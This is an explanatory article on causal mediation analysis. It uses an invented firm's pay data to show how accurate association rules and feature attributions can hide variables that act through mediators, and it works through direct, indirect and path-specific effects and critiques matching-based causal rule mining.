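# Direct and indirect causes in explanations: how an accurate rule or feature attribution can hide the path by which a variable acts

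## How can an accurate explanation hide the true cause?

People who analyse data often want to know why one group earns less than another, or why a model predicts that an applicant will default on a loan. Software often explains such outcomes with a rule or a feature attribution. A rule is an if-then statement about the data or a model's output, such as "if short experience, then pay below 50,000". A feature attribution assigns each of the model's input variables a share of the difference between one prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. Either can be entirely accurate and still mislead readers about what caused the outcome, most easily when one variable acts through another.

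A small invented firm has the problem in its simplest form. It employs 500 men and 500 women. Of the men, 70% have long experience; of the women, 40%. Everyone with long experience earns 60,000 a year and everyone with short experience earns 40,000, whatever their gender. The averages follow:

men: 0.7 × 60,000 + 0.3 × 40,000 = 54,000

women: 0.4 × 60,000 + 0.6 × 40,000 = 48,000

Suppose also that gender causes the difference in experience, perhaps because managers give women fewer of the early postings that persuade people to stay. Gender then affects pay, but only through experience.

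Programs that search data for rules usually score them by support and confidence. The support of a condition is the share of records that meet it. Confidence, in the standard definition that *Causal Inference in Observational Data* (2016) sets out, is a ratio of two supports:

confidence(X ⇒ Y) = support(X and Y) / support(X) = P(Y | X)

The confidence of a rule "X, so Y" is the probability of Y among the records where X holds. Women make up 50% of the firm's staff, and women earning less than 50,000 make up 30% of the staff, so the rule "woman, so below 50,000" has a confidence of 60%.

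| Rule | Employees who meet the "if" part | Of these, employees who meet the "then" part | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, so below 50,000 | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Man, so above 50,000 | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Short experience, so below 50,000 | 450 | 450 | 100% |

All three are true as statements of frequency, and the gender rule is also based on a real cause. If gender had made no difference to careers at this firm, 70% of the women would have long experience too, and the women's average would be 54,000.

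However, the rule doesn't show how gender affects salary, and the right remedy depends on that. A director who reads "woman, so below 50,000" will probably suspect that the firm pays women less for the same work, and order equal pay for equal experience. The firm already does that, so the order would change nobody's salary. The gap of 6,000 is the 30-percentage-point difference between the shares of men and women with long experience, multiplied by the 20,000 premium for that experience. Either raising the share of women with long experience from 40% to 55% or cutting the premium to 10,000 would halve the gap.

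In *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, Rass and Dallinger (2025) used a script to generate salaries that rose with experience, grades and the reputation of an employee's university. The script gave women less experience in general, so gender lowered pay only through experience. Their program, which fits a regression to a large set of candidate rules, still returned "if Gender is female then Salary is low". They write that some explanations can "hide true causes, but still remain true". They knew the true cause because they had written the script, but an analyst with real payroll data would not know how the salaries were determined.

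### Mediators, confounders and colliders

Confidence does not measure causal direction. Reversing the gender rule to "below 50,000, so woman" raises its confidence to 67% (300 of 450), although nobody's salary affects their gender. *Assessing the statistical significance of association rules* (2014) cautions that association rules are not logical implications and need not represent any causal relation. Analysts record direction in a causal graph, a kind of diagram that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in the 1920s. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B.

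"Directly" is always relative to the variables in the graph. Someone who knew only the gender and pay of the firm's employees would draw a single arrow from one to the other. Adding experience replaces that arrow with two:

gender → experience → pay

Experience is a mediator, a variable on the causal path between a cause and its outcome. Because no arrow runs directly from gender to pay, the whole effect of 6,000 is indirect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses a similar hiring example, in which an applicant's sex affects qualifications, which affect hiring. Pearl notes that discrimination suits depend on whether sex also affects hiring directly.

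Now add parking. The firm has 500 parking spaces and favours experienced staff when it hands them out, so that 350 go to the 550 people with long experience and 150 to the 450 with short. Parking has no influence on pay:

parking space ← experience → pay

Experience is a confounder for this pair of variables, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. A variable can therefore be a mediator for one question and a confounder for another.

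The parking numbers match the gender numbers exactly. Of the 500 employees without a space, 300 have short experience, so the rule "no parking space, so below 50,000" has a confidence of 60%. People without a space average 48,000 and people with one average 54,000. Once an analyst knows an employee's experience, neither gender nor parking improves a forecast of pay. Gender is still an indirect cause of pay, because ending its influence on experience would raise women's average pay by 6,000. Parking is only a correlate, since building 500 more spaces would not raise anyone's salary. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes the gender case in general form. In a chain from X to M to Y, X is a cause of Y but is statistically redundant once M is known.

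In *Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset*, Li, Levy and colleagues (2025) work with answers from the annual developer survey run by Stack Overflow, a programming website. They imagine a researcher who wants to raise salaries in high technology and uses ordinary rule-finding methods. She may find that people who live in the United States and identify as straight tend to earn more. Li, Levy and colleagues argue that the country's economy explains most of this difference and that sexual orientation has nothing to do with it, so the rule cannot serve as advice.

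Even methods built to separate causes from correlates can fail to distinguish the two cases. *From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2015) tests a candidate rule by pairing records that differ in the suspected cause but agree on a set of control variables, then checking whether outcomes differ within the pairs. To test whether gender causes a difference in salary, the paper proposes controlling for education, profession, experience and location. At the invented firm, this method would pair each woman with a man of equal experience, find equal pay in every pair, and conclude that gender has no effect on pay. That conclusion is correct if the question is whether gender affects pay by some route other than experience, but wrong if the question is whether gender affects pay at all.

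An illustration by Li and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. In a made-up table, 61% of men and 52% of women have low salaries, which supports the rule "man, so low salary". The pattern reverses when the table is split by education. Among college graduates, 20% of men and 27% of women have low salaries, and among everyone else, 64% of men and 71% of women do. Li and colleagues present the reversal as evidence that an association need not be causal. But 44% of the women in the table went to college and only 8% of the men, and the same counts could arise in two ways. If gender influenced who went to college, education is a mediator, and the original rule reflects a real effect that runs through schooling. If the imbalance came only from how the sample was collected, the rule reflects no such effect.

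A collider has its arrows pointing inward. Suppose the firm has a northern and a southern site, each with 250 men and 250 women, and runs a mentoring scheme for all women and for everyone in the north:

gender → mentoring scheme ← site

Gender and site are unrelated across the firm but strongly related among people in the scheme, where every man works in the north and the women are split evenly between the two sites. An analyst who had data only on participants would find the rule "man, so northern site" with a confidence of 100%, although neither variable affects the other and they share no cause. Holding participation fixed creates this false association. Holding a confounder fixed removes a false association, while holding a mediator fixed removes a real effect. An analyst therefore needs some idea of the graph before deciding what to hold fixed.

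### Accurate about what?

An explanation can be accurate about the data, the model or the causes in the world. It is accurate about the data if it matches the frequencies in the records. It is accurate about the model if it correctly describes how the model turns inputs into an output. To be accurate about the causes, it must correctly describe what would change if somebody intervened.

Suppose someone trains a model on the firm's records, with gender, parking and experience as inputs, and the model learns the pay scale exactly: 40,000, plus 20,000 for long experience. "Women here earn less" is then accurate about the data, "the model ignores gender" is accurate about the model, and "gender affects pay" is accurate about the world. They sound as if they conflict, and they do not. Raskutti and colleagues draw finer lines than these, separating statistical, predictive, functional and causal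 relevance. Applied to the firm, their distinctions come out like this:

| Question | Gender | Parking space | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does average pay differ with it? | Yes | Yes | Data |
| Does it add information about pay for someone who knows experience? | No | No | Data |
| Would the best forecast from all three inputs get worse without it? | No | No | Data |
| Does the trained model's output change with it, other inputs fixed? | No | No | Model |
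| Does it affect pay, by any route? | Yes | No | World |

Only the last row separates the cause from the bystander, and no amount of care over the other four would fill it in. (Nobody can reassign an employee's gender, of course. The practical version of the last question is whether pay would change if gender stopped influencing experience.)

Researchers on feature attribution have argued for years over the first two senses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on how the explanation will be used. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did with her file, so her explanation should be true to the model. A cancer biologist who trains a model on gene activity is less interested in the model than in finding the genes that matter, so the attribution should follow correlations in the data. To test the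 second claim, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The attributions that followed the correlations recovered more of the 40. Such attributions are useful for deciding which genes to study next, but they are not a list of causes, because the method spreads credit over genes that vary together, whether or not each one affects the response.

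*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from learning about the phenomenon behind it, and argues that even well-designed methods for the second task reveal only associations unless the analyst adds further assumptions. Applied work often leaves out those assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published papers, including that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and finds that no standard attribution method supports them without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

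Researchers disagree about how far the causal sense should take priority. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that the long disagreement over what counts as a correct explanation persists because the field has neglected its proper target, the causal model of the system being asked about. Raskutti and colleagues see several separate questions and no universally correct notion of importance. The two views are closer than they look, because Karimi also treats a trained model as a causal system, with inputs that produce outputs, and keeps it distinct from the causal model of the world. For Karimi, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while how much weight a model gives to gender is a question about the model. Both sides would say that someone who answers the pay question by inspecting the model has answered a different question.

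### What rules and attributions leave out

Rules and attributions tend to omit different parts of a causal chain. The rule "Woman, so below 50,000" links gender to pay but omits the mediator, experience. An attribution for the trained model is likely to omit earlier causes that act through the mediator. For a woman with short experience, the model predicts 40,000, against a firm-wide average of 51,000. One widely used kind of attribution assigns the whole 11,000 shortfall to experience and none to gender. This describes the model exactly, but she might reasonably conclude from it that her gender had nothing to do with her pay.

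These tendencies have exceptions. The rule "short experience, so below 50,000" includes the mediator but omits gender, and some kinds of attribution do give gender a share. Rass and Dallinger suggest a partial fix for rules. After finding that low experience goes with low salary, they would run the search again with experience as the outcome, which can yield "if Gender is female then Experience is low". At the invented firm, the two links would be "woman, so short experience", with a confidence of 60%, and "short experience, so below 50,000", with 100%. Their product is 60%, the same confidence as the original gender rule, but the chain also shows the path through experience. The same search would also produce "no parking space, so short experience", again at 60%, and that link can be combined with the pay rule in the same way.

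## What are direct and indirect effects, and how are they calculated?

Chaining two rules brings out the path from gender to pay, but their confidences give no amount in money. Mediation analysis, the part of statistics that divides an effect among the paths that carry it, does. In its simplest version every relationship is linear, so each cause adds a fixed amount to its outcome whatever values the other variables take. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, describes this case with two equations, which in slightly simpler symbols are:

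M = aX + U

Y = bM + cX + V

Here X is the cause, M the mediator and Y the outcome, while U and V stand for everything else that affects M and Y. Replacing M in the equation for Y gives:

Y = (ab + c)X + bU + V

A one-unit increase in X therefore changes Y by ab + c, which is the total effect. The direct effect is c, the coefficient on the arrow from X to Y. The indirect effect is ab, the product of the coefficients along the path through M.

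At the invented firm, let X be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let M be 1 for long experience and 0 for short. Then a is −0.3, b is 20,000 and c is zero, so the whole gap of 6,000 is indirect.

If the firm also paid every woman 2,000 less than a man with the same experience, the direct effect would be −2,000. The indirect effect would still be −6,000, and women's average pay would be 8,000 below men's.

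### A firm with two pay scales

The calculation is harder if the penalty varies with experience. In a second version of the pay example, the firm pays women 56,000 with long experience and 38,000 with short. Men still earn 60,000 and 40,000, and 70% of men and 40% of women still have long experience. Long experience now raises a woman's pay by 18,000 a year and a man's by 20,000, so b has two possible values and the product ab could be −5,400 or −6,000. Statisticians use the term interaction when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

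*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and later work by Pearl (2001) developed an approach that does not need linear equations. It uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Y(woman) is the pay an employee would receive if the firm had always treated that employee as it treats women, and M(woman) is the experience the employee would then have. Y(woman, long) is pay on the women's scale with long experience. These terms can be nested, so Y(woman, M(man)) is pay on the women's scale with the experience the same employee would have gained as a man.

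Four averages cover the possible combinations of pay scale and experience:

| | Men's experience (70% long) | Women's experience (40% long) |
|---|---|---|
| Men's pay scale | 54,000 | 48,000 |
| Women's pay scale | 50,600 | 45,200 |

The men's actual average is 54,000 and the women's is 45,200. The other two figures describe hypothetical workforces, and an analyst needs them to separate the direct and indirect paths.

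In the definitions that follow, E stands for an average over employees. The total effect is the change in average pay when gender changes and experience is free to respond:

total effect = E[Y(woman)] − E[Y(man)] = 45,200 − 54,000 = −8,800

A controlled direct effect compares the two pay scales with everybody's experience at the same chosen level, m:

controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(woman, m)] − E[Y(man, m)]

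It is −4,000 at long experience and −2,000 at short. The natural direct effect needs no chosen level. It gives each employee the experience he or she would have had as a man, and changes only the pay scale:

natural direct effect = E[Y(woman, M(man))] − E[Y(man)] = 50,600 − 54,000 = −3,400

The natural indirect effect keeps everyone on the men's pay scale and changes only experience:

natural indirect effect = E[Y(man, M(woman))] − E[Y(man)] = 48,000 − 54,000 = −6,000

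Pearl interprets the natural effects as the results of policies. In his hiring example, the direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if men had the qualifications that women have. At the firm, moving the men to the women's pay scale would lower the men's average pay by 3,400. Keeping the men on their present scale but giving them the women's careers would lower it by 6,000.

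There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed can block a path through a mediator but not a direct arrow. In a 2000 book, Pearl treated indirect effects as having no practical meaning for this reason. Nested counterfactuals later gave them a practical meaning. The natural direct effect is older. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) traces it to Robins and Greenland, who called it the pure direct effect.

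Natural and controlled direct effects can differ widely, as an example in Pearl's paper shows. A drug gives people headaches. One patient takes aspirin if and only if he is on the drug, and the drug works for him only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because without the drug he would take no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing for him. Its controlled direct effect when he takes aspirin is not zero. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin needs the controlled effects, while a manufacturer hoping to remove the headaches needs the natural one, since patients like this would stop taking aspirin once the headaches were gone and the drug would stop working for them.

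### The mediation formula

Both natural effects involve combinations that nobody observes. Pearl showed that ordinary averages and proportions are nevertheless enough to calculate them, provided that no hidden common causes link the variables. In the simplest case, where nothing confounds gender and experience either, his result is now known as the mediation formula:

natural direct effect = Σ [E(Y | woman, m) − E(Y | man, m)] × P(m | man)

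natural indirect effect = Σ E(Y | man, m) × [P(m | woman) − P(m | man)]

The sums run over the levels of experience, m. E(Y | woman, m) is the average pay of women with that experience, and P(m | man) is the share of men who have it. For the firm:

natural direct effect = −4,000 × 0.7 − 2,000 × 0.3 = −3,400

natural indirect effect = 60,000 × (0.4 − 0.7) + 40,000 × (0.6 − 0.3) = −6,000

The natural direct effect is thus a weighted average of the controlled ones, and the men's experience supplies the weights.

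### Why the natural effects do not add up

The two natural effects sum to −9,400, which is 600 more than the actual gap of 8,800. Interaction accounts for the difference. A woman with long experience earns 4,000 less than a comparable man, and a woman with short experience 2,000 less. The natural direct effect applies these penalties to a workforce in which 70% have long experience, but only 40% of the firm's women do. The other 30 percentage points face a penalty that is 2,000 smaller, and 0.3 × 2,000 is 600. The same figure comes from multiplying the difference in the experience premium by the difference in experience:

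(18,000 − 20,000) × (0.4 − 0.7) = +600

*Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* lists this term as the mediated interaction, the part of an effect due to mediation and interaction together. It belongs to a four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. The method also splits the natural direct effect in two, after the analyst chooses a reference level for the mediator. With short experience as the reference, the firm's gap divides like this:

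| Part of the total effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Neither mediation nor interaction (the penalty at short experience) | −2,000 |
| Interaction only (a further 2,000 for the 70% with long experience) | −1,400 |
| Mediation only (the natural indirect effect) | −6,000 |
| Mediation and interaction together | +600 |
| Total | −8,800 |

With long experience as the reference, the −2,000 becomes −4,000 and the −1,400 becomes +600. Their sum is still −3,400.

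Because of the interaction, there are also two answers to how much of the gap is due to experience. Giving the men the women's experience lowers the men's average by 6,000, which is 68% of the gap. Giving the women the men's experience, while keeping the women's pay scale, raises the women's average from 45,200 to 50,600, an increase of 5,400, or 61% of the gap.

Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here that is −3,400 − 5,400 = −8,800. Weinberger calls the −6,000 a sufficient effect, because experience would produce it if nothing else changed. The necessary effect, −5,400, is the amount that would disappear if only the difference in experience were removed. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the same distinction "pure" and "total". Introductory accounts such as *Causal mediation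 analysis* divide the total effect into a natural direct and a natural indirect effect, but when the cause and the mediator interact, the two add up exactly only if one is pure and the other total.

Which figures the director should use depends on the order of the reforms. Equalising experience first would raise women's average pay by 5,400, and then equalising the pay scales would add 3,400. Equalising the pay scales first would raise it by 2,800, and then equalising experience would add 6,000. Each reform adds 600 more when it comes second. The statement "experience accounts for 68% of the gap" is therefore incomplete without the starting point.

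Interaction can produce a much larger difference than seven percentage points. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* borrows an example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated proteins, and the indirect effect is zero because the proteins do nothing without the drug. The drug still works, so its total effect is not zero. Weinberger describes the opposite extreme, in which either path alone would produce the whole outcome, so adding the two effects counts it twice.

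### Effects that cancel

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. In 1976 the philosopher Germund Hesslow gave the example of the contraceptive pill and thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pill produces a chemical in the blood that makes clots more likely. But it also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of clots. Hitchcock writes in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) that the pill lowers the overall risk among women under 35 who are fertile, sexually active and otherwise at low risk of thrombosis.

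The two paths could also cancel exactly. As an invented example, suppose that a woman who is not pregnant and does not take the pill has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, that pregnancy adds 5 in 1,000, and that the pill adds 2 in 1,000. Suppose also that 40% of the women who do not take the pill become pregnant, and that none of the women who take it do.

without the pill: 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 in 1,000

with the pill: 1 + 2 = 3 in 1,000

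The direct effect is +2 in 1,000, the indirect effect is −2 in 1,000, and the total effect is zero. The rules "takes the pill, so thrombosis" and "does not take the pill, so thrombosis" both have a confidence of 0.3%. A program searching for conditions that change the rate of thrombosis would return neither rule, although the pill does cause clots. If the records include pregnancy, the direct effect can be found by comparing women who are not pregnant, whose rate is 3 in 1,000 with the pill and 1 in 1,000 without it. But a program that discards any variable not associated with thrombosis on its own would never make that comparison.

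The total effect also depends on who takes the pill. If only 10% of the women would otherwise become pregnant, the group's average risk without the pill would be 1.5 in 1,000, and the pill would double it. The direct effect would still be 2 in 1,000. Pearl argues that researchers care about the direct effect here because it reflects biology that doesn't vary with marital status or anything else that affects the chance of pregnancy.

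Hitchcock thinks that neither the total effect nor the direct effect should be singled out as *the* causal effect, and that which one matters depends on the decision being made. He imagines Carla, who is likely to become pregnant but refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. This is a mistake, because the pill's total effect would be to lower her risk. A manufacturer would make the opposite mistake if it refused to develop a safer pill because the present one already prevents thrombosis. The manufacturer could remove the direct effect, and Hitchcock notes that manufacturers have largely done so since Hesslow wrote.

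Philosophers argued for years over whether an effect "along a path" is a real quantity. Ellery Eells accepted that the pill affects both pregnancy and the blood chemical, and that each of these affects thrombosis, but he denied that the pill is relevant to thrombosis in two ways within any group of women. Nancy Cartwright tried to separate the paths by asking which women had avoided pregnancy because of the pill and which would have avoided it anyway. Weinberger thinks the mistake in this debate was to look for differences between women. On his account, the direct effect depends on a counterfactual about the same woman, namely how the pill would change her risk if it left her chance of pregnancy unchanged. This effect can have a definite value even if every woman in the group is alike.

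### Direct, given which variables?

Hesslow's direct effect acts through a chemical in the blood. It counts as direct only because the calculation left the chemical out. Adding the chemical to the graph would make this a second indirect effect.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, follow this thought to its end. They set out to explain an image classifier that judges whether a person in a photograph is young. Its inputs are pixels, which make poor explanations, so they drew a causal graph of concepts such as "young", "grey hair" and "glasses", and used an image generator to alter photographs to match. They then compared three possible graphs:

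| Concepts in the graph | Path from "young" to the prediction | Direct share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Young | young → image → prediction | All |
| Young, grey hair, glasses | partly through hair and glasses | Some |
| Young and every visible feature | entirely through the features | None |

Age has the same effect on the prediction in all three graphs, because the photographs and the classifier have not changed. Only the middle graph was part of the experiments. The graph with every visible feature is a thought experiment.

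For the middle graph, they estimated the probability that making a young person old would change the classification from young to old. It was 97.2% when hair and glasses could change with age, and 96.6% when they were held fixed to leave only the direct effect. Averaged over many photographs, these two mediators made little difference. For one woman, however, the probabilities were 12.1% and zero, so the whole effect of age on her classification went through hair and glasses.

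Bjøru and colleagues conclude that direct influence is not a consistent measure and that the total effect is more reliable. This is a fair objection to a direct effect reported on its own, but it is weaker when the mediators are named. "The effect of gender on pay that does not pass through experience" is a definite quantity, and often the one people want to know. An employer who reports no direct effect of gender without listing the mediators has said very little, because the result depends on which mediators are included. Suppose the firm has two pay scales because managers make lower starting offers to women. Adding starting offers to the graph would change the natural direct effect from −3,400 to zero without changing anyone's salary.

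### Path-specific effects

Each new mediator can also add new paths. Suppose that gender affects both experience and job grade, that experience affects grade, and that pay depends on experience and grade. Gender now reaches pay by three routes:

gender → experience → pay

gender → grade → pay

gender → experience → grade → pay

All three are indirect, but they call for different remedies. For example, fairer promotion decisions would affect only the route through grade and would not change the difference in experience.

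A path-specific effect is how much the outcome would change if a change in the cause travelled only along a chosen path or set of paths. For a single path in a linear model, it is again a product of coefficients. If being a woman lowered the chance of long experience by 0.3, long experience raised the chance of a senior grade by 0.6, and a senior grade added 10,000 to pay, the effect along the longest path would be −0.3 × 0.6 × 10,000 = −1,800.

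Without linearity, an analyst cannot isolate that route by holding variables fixed, because experience and grade both have to change along it. Pearl's solution is to let the change pass along some arrows and not others. For the route gender → experience → grade → pay, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Work out the experience that the employee would gain as a woman.
2. Work out the grade that a man with that experience would reach.
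3. Work out pay from that grade, but with the experience that the employee would have gained as a man.
4. Subtract the pay that the employee would receive as a man throughout.

The same procedure gives the natural direct and indirect effects as special cases. The change passes only along the arrow from cause to outcome for the direct effect, and along every other arrow for the indirect effect.

Pearl points out that data do not, in general, determine the effect along this particular route, even when there are no hidden common causes. The calculation uses the experience an employee would have as a woman to determine the grade, and the experience the same employee would have as a man to determine the pay. No personnel file contains both values.

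## Why do rules name variables that act only through others?

A mediation analysis starts from a causal graph, but a program that searches data for rules usually has only a table of records and a score for ranking conditions. The common scores measure how strongly a condition is associated with an outcome, so a condition can score well whether it affects the outcome directly, affects it through another variable, or doesn't affect it at all.

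### How programs score a rule

Association-rule miners find things that often occur together, such as items in a shopping basket. The best-known algorithm, Apriori, first finds the combinations with enough support. To save time, it skips any combination that contains a rare one, since adding a condition can never make a combination more common. It then keeps the rules whose confidence exceeds a threshold.

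Confidence alone can flatter a rule. At the invented firm 45% of the staff earn below 50,000, so a rule with that conclusion and a confidence of 45% would be no better than guessing. Lift corrects for this by dividing a rule's confidence by the overall share, which gives 60% / 45% = 1.33 for "woman, so below 50,000". The odds ratio compares two groups instead. The odds of low pay are 300 to 200 among women and 150 to 350 among men:

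odds ratio = (300 / 200) / (150 / 350) = 3.5

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Decision-tree learners greedily split the records on whichever single condition most improves a score, then split each part again. One common score is Gini impurity, the chance that two random picks from a group have different outcomes. For the whole firm, it is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. Splitting the staff by gender lowers the average impurity to 0.450, a gain of 0.045.

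| Condition for "below 50,000" | Confidence | Lift | Odds ratio | Gain in purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 60% | 1.33 | 3.5 | 0.045 |
| No parking space | 60% | 1.33 | 3.5 | 0.045 |
| Short experience | 100% | 2.22 | Infinite | 0.495 |

Gender and parking tie on every score, although gender affects pay indirectly and parking has no effect on it. Lift and the odds ratio also stay the same when the two halves of a rule are swapped, so they cannot show the direction of an effect. Li and colleagues, who proposed the matching method for causal rules in 2015, give the example "pizza, so garlic bread". Neither purchase causes the other, and a meal deal probably explains both.

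Newer software has changed how rule miners find rules more than how they judge them. Karabulut, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, replace the counting with a neural network already trained on many other tables. They use the network to estimate the probability of an outcome given a condition, and accept the rule if that probability is high enough. One of their rules from a set of hepatitis records is "malaise and anorexia, so the patient lives". This rule is not a reason to treat hepatitis by taking away the patient's appetite.

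Knowing the order of events does not solve the problem either, because a common cause can produce one effect before another. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) warns that rules about which events follow which in distributed software "support no causal reading".

### Missing, coarse and mistaken records

An association-rule miner lists every rule that passes its thresholds, so with a minimum confidence of 55% it would list the gender rule alongside the experience rule even if the firm's records were perfect. A greedy learner would split the staff by experience first, then stop because everybody in each group earns the same. Gender would enter its rules only if the data on experience were flawed.

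The simplest deficiency is that the firm doesn't record experience. Gender and parking then tie as the best first split, and the learner cannot determine that only one of them is a cause.

Coarse categories can produce a milder version of the same effect. Suppose another firm pays an extra 1,000 for each year of service but records service only as "under ten years" or "ten years or more". If men in the upper category average 20 years and women 16, the men earn 4,000 more on average. The rule "men with ten years or more of service have high pay" is then more accurate than the same rule without gender, although the firm pays men and women equally for equal service.

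Rule-mining algorithms often require categorical variables, so analysts create this problem themselves. Li and colleagues' method accepts only yes-or-no variables, such as "aged 20 to 39". When they applied it to an extract from the US census, they removed all the continuous variables, including age and weekly working hours.

Mistakes in the records are harder to notice, because the mediator appears to be there. Return to the original firm and suppose that its files show the wrong experience for a random 20% of men and women alike, while pay still depends on true experience. Of the 350 men with long experience, the files show 280 correctly. They also show long experience for 30 of the 150 men who have short experience. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

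| Recorded experience | Gender | Employees | Of these, truly long | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Men | 310 | 280 (90%) | 58,065 |
| Long | Women | 220 | 160 (73%) | 54,545 |
| Short | Men | 190 | 70 (37%) | 47,368 |
| Short | Women | 280 | 40 (14%) | 42,857 |

The rule "recorded long, so above 50,000" is right for 440 of 530 employees, or 83%. Adding "man" raises that to 90%, because gender helps to correct for errors in recorded experience. More women than men have short experience, so a woman recorded as having long experience is more likely than a man with the same record to have been misrecorded.

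Adding parking to the rule would raise its accuracy as much as adding gender does. The numbers for parking match those for gender, so "recorded long and has a parking space" is also right 90% of the time. The extra accuracy is not evidence that either variable affects pay directly.

An analyst could easily conclude that sex affects earnings directly. Men appear to earn about 3,500 more than women among people with long recorded experience, and about 4,500 more among those with short recorded experience. From these figures, the mediation formula gives a natural direct effect of about −3,900, which is 65% of the gap of 6,000, although the true direct effect is zero. Even if only 5% of the files were wrong, about 1,200 of the gap would look direct. Adding more records of the same quality would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

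### Testing rules by matching

Association-rule miners also return far too many rules. Li and colleagues wanted to keep only the causal ones, and adapted a method from medicine, where researchers compare people who were exposed to a risk with similar people who were not. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the conditions that are common enough among records with the outcome, and whose odds ratio with the outcome is high enough.
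2. Choose the control variables. Start with all the other variables, then drop those unrelated to the outcome, such as eye colour, and those that would leave nobody to compare.
3. Pair each record that meets the condition with one that does not but has the same values for all the controls. Ignore the outcome while pairing, choose at random if several records fit, and discard any record without a partner.
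4. Take the pairs in which only one record has the outcome. Divide the number in which it is the record that meets the condition by the number in which it is the other. Replace a count of zero with 1.
5. Accept the rule as causal if this ratio is high enough, and drop longer versions of the same rule as redundant.

The test reduced 3,108 association rules to 46 causal ones in the census data, and 56,183 to 21 in a set of thyroid records.

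Mediators enter as controls at step 2. A mediator affects the outcome, so it will normally be associated with it, and the filter that removes eye colour will keep experience. With experience as the only control, the algorithm would form 350 pairs at the invented firm, 200 with long experience and 150 with short. Both members of every pair earn the same, so the two counts in step 4 are zero. The algorithm replaces each zero with 1, which makes the ratio 1. It therefore rejects the rule "woman, so below 50,000", as it would reject a rule about any cause that acts only through the controls.

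The algorithm rejects gender as a cause of low pay when the experience records are perfect, but it would accept gender as a cause if clerical errors made 20% of them wrong. Matching on recorded experience would then produce about 114 pairs in which only the woman has low pay and about 33 in which only the man does. The ratio is 3.5, the same as the odds ratio before any matching.

Li and colleagues write that a causal rule indicates a "direct relationship given the observed variables", which is a reasonable description of what matching finds if the records are accurate. But they present the method as a way to eliminate associations that are not causal. It also eliminates indirect causes, so a rejected association may still be causal.

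In the census data, two older methods found 22 and 17 rules linking country of birth to income, while matching found one. Li and colleagues consider this a success because they think country of birth should not affect income. But it could plausibly affect people's education and occupation, which are also variables in the data. Matching on those variables would remove most of the rules whether country of birth had no effect on income or a large indirect one.

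The same problem affects Li and colleagues' made-up example of "man, so low salary", in which the association reverses among people with the same education. The odds ratio is 1.43 for the whole table, but 0.67 among college graduates and 0.72 among everyone else. They conclude that we should use a matched comparison to judge such rules.

Nobody's schooling changes their gender, so unless the sample is skewed, education is more plausibly a mediator than a confounder. If it is, and nothing else confounds the variables, the mediation formula divides the effect of being a man rather than a woman on the chance of a low salary:

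total effect = 60.7% − 52.0% = +8.7 percentage points

natural direct effect = −7.2 points

natural indirect effect = +15.8 points

(The remaining 0.1 comes from interaction and rounding.) Men are less likely to have low salaries than women with the same education, but far fewer of them went to college, which more than cancels the advantage. As with the contraceptive pill, the direct path and the path through education have opposite signs. The reversal would not then be evidence against the original rule. Comparing people with the same education is appropriate for asking whether employers favour men, but not for asking whether being a man raises the chance of low pay.

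*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) checks whether a treatment is unrelated to the outcome once the mediators are known. This is a joint test that the treatment has no direct effect and that the data can identify its indirect effects. At the invented firm, the matching algorithm rejects gender because it finds no association after adjustment, but under this approach the same finding would be evidence that gender acts through experience.

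### Later methods with the same omission

Target-trial emulation is a stricter way to plan such comparisons. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then imitate it with existing records. In *CRTRE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to rules mined from medical data with Apriori. They treat each rule as a variable and weight the records to make these variables as nearly uncorrelated as possible. A rule's score then depends on how well it predicts the outcome in the reweighted data.

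Weights that removed the correlation between gender and experience would also remove the pay gap at the firm. Gender would then score zero, so the method estimates something closer to a direct effect. In a real trial, by contrast, randomisation balances the variables that come before the treatment but lets those that come after it respond. Wang and colleagues describe no step that separates these two kinds of variable.

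Three physicians rated the rules, and the method's scores agreed with their ratings better than rival methods' scores did. The correlations were modest, between 0.34 and 0.53 for three diseases. But a physician could rate a rule highly whether it named a direct cause, an indirect cause or a useful symptom.

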